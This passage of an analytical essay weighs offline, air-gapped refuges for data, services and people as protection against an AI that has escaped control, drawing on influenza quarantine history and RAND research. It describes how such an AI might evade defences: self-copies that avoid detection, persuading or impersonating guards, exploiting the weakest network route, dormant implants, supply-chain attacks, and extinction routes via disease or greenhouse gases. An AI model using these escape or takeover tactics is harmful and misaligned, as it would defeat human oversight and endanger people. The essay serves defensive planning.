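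Influenza often caused a fever that a doctor could detect with a thermometer, but infected files have no such general symptom. A defender who knew the original weights file could search for identical copies, but even a trivial change to a copy would defeat a simple comparison. Air and colleagues found that their agents set up copies in many different ways, which makes it harder to write one rule that recognises them all.

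Pago Pago could also rely on its guards, because the chiefs' patrols were protecting their own families. Unlike influenza, an AI could try to persuade an employee to carry something across an air gap. The UK AI Security Institute found that larger models were better at changing people's political opinions in conversation. Training a small open model for persuasion could make it about as persuasive as much larger ones, though this also made its claims less accurate. But changing someone's mind about politics is probably easier than getting a guard to break a rule that protects the guard's own town, so these experiments are only indirect evidence that an AI could do the latter.

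An AI might get past a loyal guard by pretending to be a supplier with an urgent repair. The captain of the *Talune* kept quiet about sickness to avoid a delay, and an engineer could be just as reluctant to hold up a repair while someone checked it. Requiring two people to approve every delivery would help, unless the same message deceived them both.

An AI could also look for the weakest entrance, whereas influenza reached a port only if a ship happened to carry it there. Suppose an isolated network has ten routes in. An infected delivery has a 0.1 percent chance of getting through each of nine routes and a 10 percent chance of getting through the tenth, perhaps a contractor's laptop. If 20 infected deliveries arrived by random routes, the network would have an 80 percent chance of escaping infection. If an attacker sent all 20 by the weakest route, the chance would be 12 percent. Assuming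 that refuges fail independently is also less safe, because an attack that works at one site may work at every site with the same equipment.

Influenza patients soon stopped being infectious and the pandemic ended, but an AI copy could run for as long as it had power, and a copy on an unplugged drive could survive for years without running at all. Influenza may also have become milder as it spread, but *Self-Replicating Language Models* points out that Darwinian evolution does not occur when an agent copies its weights file perfectly. Such copies would not become more or less dangerous by chance.

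People could still end an AI outbreak by fixing the security flaws the AI used, deleting its copies and cutting off its supply of rented computers. But somebody would have to stop the AI, whereas the people of American Samoa only had to keep influenza out until it subsided elsewhere.

### The case for offline refuges

An AI can't alter a backup that no computer can reach, however capable the AI is, just as NotPetya could not wipe the Maersk server that had lost power. The backup would be useful even before its owner knew how the AI had got in, though reconnecting would be risky until someone found out.

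The shortage of suitable hosts also helps defenders. A leading model may need far more hardware than the small Qwen models, so there could be few places for a stolen copy to run. If defenders secured or disconnected most large data centres, the AI might have to use smaller models or scattered machines. This advantage could shrink, however, because the smaller models in Air and colleagues' tests are already within the size range that the research group Epoch AI considers feasible for consumer graphics cards.

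People inside a refuge could also benefit from waiting. Samoa's closed border kept COVID-19 out until most people could get a vaccine. A power company that disconnected during an AI outbreak could wait for others to identify the attack and fix the flaws it used. The delay would help only if somebody used it to find a remedy, which would require working computers and a way to communicate.

Essential services that can run offline might also make stronger countermeasures possible. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considered what the United States could do by itself, at short notice, if a rogue AI had spread worldwide and threatened catastrophe. He examined three options:

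- Shutting down the internet would stop the AI from spreading or make it harder for copies to coordinate.
- Electromagnetic pulses from nuclear weapons exploded high above the ground might destroy the electronics it depended on.
- Specialised AI tools might compete with it for computing power, or find and delete its copies.

Vermeer doubts that any of these would work reliably. The internet has more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks connect to each other, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the system that translates website names into numerical addresses might be more practical, since nine of the twelve organisations that run its main servers have headquarters in the United States. But a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would have to organise its removal without the internet.

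He also warns that a shutdown without preparation would massively harm the economy and significantly harm people's well-being. If water, power and hospitals could operate for three months without outside connections, as the Australian Signals Directorate wants for vital systems, far fewer people would die in a shutdown, and a government might be willing to order one sooner. Vermeer does not make this argument. He left out local measures such as dividing networks and cutting power to data centres, though he thinks they would probably be critical parts of an overall strategy.

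An electromagnetic pulse could damage offline computers as well as connected ones. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to expose the whole contiguous United States to a pulse near full strength, and other countries could mistake them for a nuclear attack. Walls weaken the pulse, and equipment attached to long cables picks up more of it. A backup on a shelf in a metal-clad building might therefore survive even if the electricity grid did not, but people would need power to use it.

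Vermeer finds the specialised AI tools somewhat more promising, but they are highly speculative and could get out of control. Some would also have to copy themselves onto other people's computers, which would give operators another reason to have an air gap.

Other RAND researchers are more optimistic about protecting infrastructure. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* quotes their paper, in which they expect it to be possible to "design practical safeguards" against attacks by a future superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. If such defences worked, they would protect against AI used by criminals or hostile governments as well as AI that had escaped control. They would also work against open-weight models, which developers can't withdraw once people have downloaded them.

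### The case against

An AI that could plan might get into an electricity company's control system or backups before the company disconnected them, and leave a small program set to run months later, even if they were offline by then. Human attackers already do similar things, so the danger does not depend on an extremely capable AI.

The AI could also wait for the refuge to reconnect. Suppose operators have enough supplies to stay isolated for three months. If the AI attacked at once and then went quiet, they might think the danger had passed. Gunnison's residents grew tired of quarantine after eleven weeks, and a company losing money every day might be less patient. Waiting would have some drawbacks for the AI, since copies on rented machines would need money and investigators would have longer to find them. But a copy on an unplugged drive would avoid most of these problems, as long as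 something or someone eventually restarted it.

Offline systems also wear out. A power station needs spare parts, fuel and engineers, and an AI could attack the companies that provide them without crossing the power station's air gap. The refuge would have to choose between going without supplies and accepting them from a company the AI might control. NotPetya reached its victims in a software update from a company they trusted, and the ship that brought winter supplies to Okak, in Labrador, also brought influenza.

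Stockpiles, hand-operated controls and spare parts shared between operators would postpone this choice. They would not let a modern electricity grid run indefinitely, because the factories that make its transformers and computer chips depend on long supply chains.

The AI might be able to harm a refuge without touching its computers. It could cause a blackout at a water company's electricity supplier, or deceive people into sabotaging equipment. An air gap stops network traffic, but not a fire, a fuel shortage or a disease. Vermeer considers only the most extreme cases, in which the AI could affect the physical world as well as computers and continue without human maintenance. An offline refuge would have a much better chance against a less capable AI that needed people to keep the power on.

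### Refuges for data, services and people

Data is the easiest of the three to protect. A disk can sit on a shelf for years at little cost, so an AI gains less by waiting than it would against a power station or an island. But the backup has to be readable as well as clean. A hospital that kept its patient records offline would have little use for them if it lost the only program that could open them.

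Different data also loses value at different speeds. A ten-year-old copy of an engineering manual may still be useful, but last month's list of hospital patients may not be. For some purposes paper would be a better refuge than a disk, because people can read it without electricity and an AI elsewhere can't change it.

A service is harder to protect because it has to keep running. A water company needs electricity, chemicals and staff as well as clean control computers. But if employees could open valves and measure water quality by hand, the company could supply some water even after losing its control system. Working by hand would be slower and take more people, and the employees would have to practise beforehand.

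Protecting people is a different problem, because AI could endanger someone who doesn't own a computer. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer describes what he and two colleagues found when they asked whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried. They considered nuclear war, disease and climate change in turn, expecting to find no scenario in which AI was clearly an extinction threat.

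Nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if the AI launched all of the world's 12,000-plus warheads. People live in too many places, and there are not enough weapons to irradiate all the usable farmland. The team thought disease was a plausible threat, because a combination of engineered pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. The "key limitation" was that some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to infect or kill them in some other way.

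Geographic refuges might therefore protect people from an AI even though air-gapped computers could not, provided that nobody had already released the disease inside. But if an island depended on connected computers to run its port, desalination plant and power station, its people might keep the disease out and still be unable to survive for long.

Isolation would not help against the team's climate scenario. Some industrial greenhouse gases are much more powerful than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, could make the whole planet too hot to live on. Islands would heat up too, so people would have to stop the AI from producing the gases.

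Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction in any of these ways. It would have to adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the physical systems that could cause it, persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and be able to continue without human support. Vermeer calls the task immensely challenging but not impossible. Keeping dangerous machinery under offline control would make it harder for an AI to gain control of the physical systems. The guards would matter for the persuasion requirement, because an AI could persuade the staff of even a perfectly isolated chemical plant to make the gases.

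Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI in control of the world could force one part of the population to kill another, or have a small group make weapons under a false pretext. There would be "no hurry", because the AI might keep control for billions of years. A community that had stocked up for a pandemic could not wait that long.

The objection is convincing if the AI already has lasting control over everyone, but that is a large assumption. An AI that still depended on people to run power stations and make chips could not safely let the economy collapse while it looked for the last survivors. Communities that controlled their own food, water and electricity would also be harder to coerce. Offline systems are therefore probably more useful for preventing an AI from gaining that control than for surviving afterwards.
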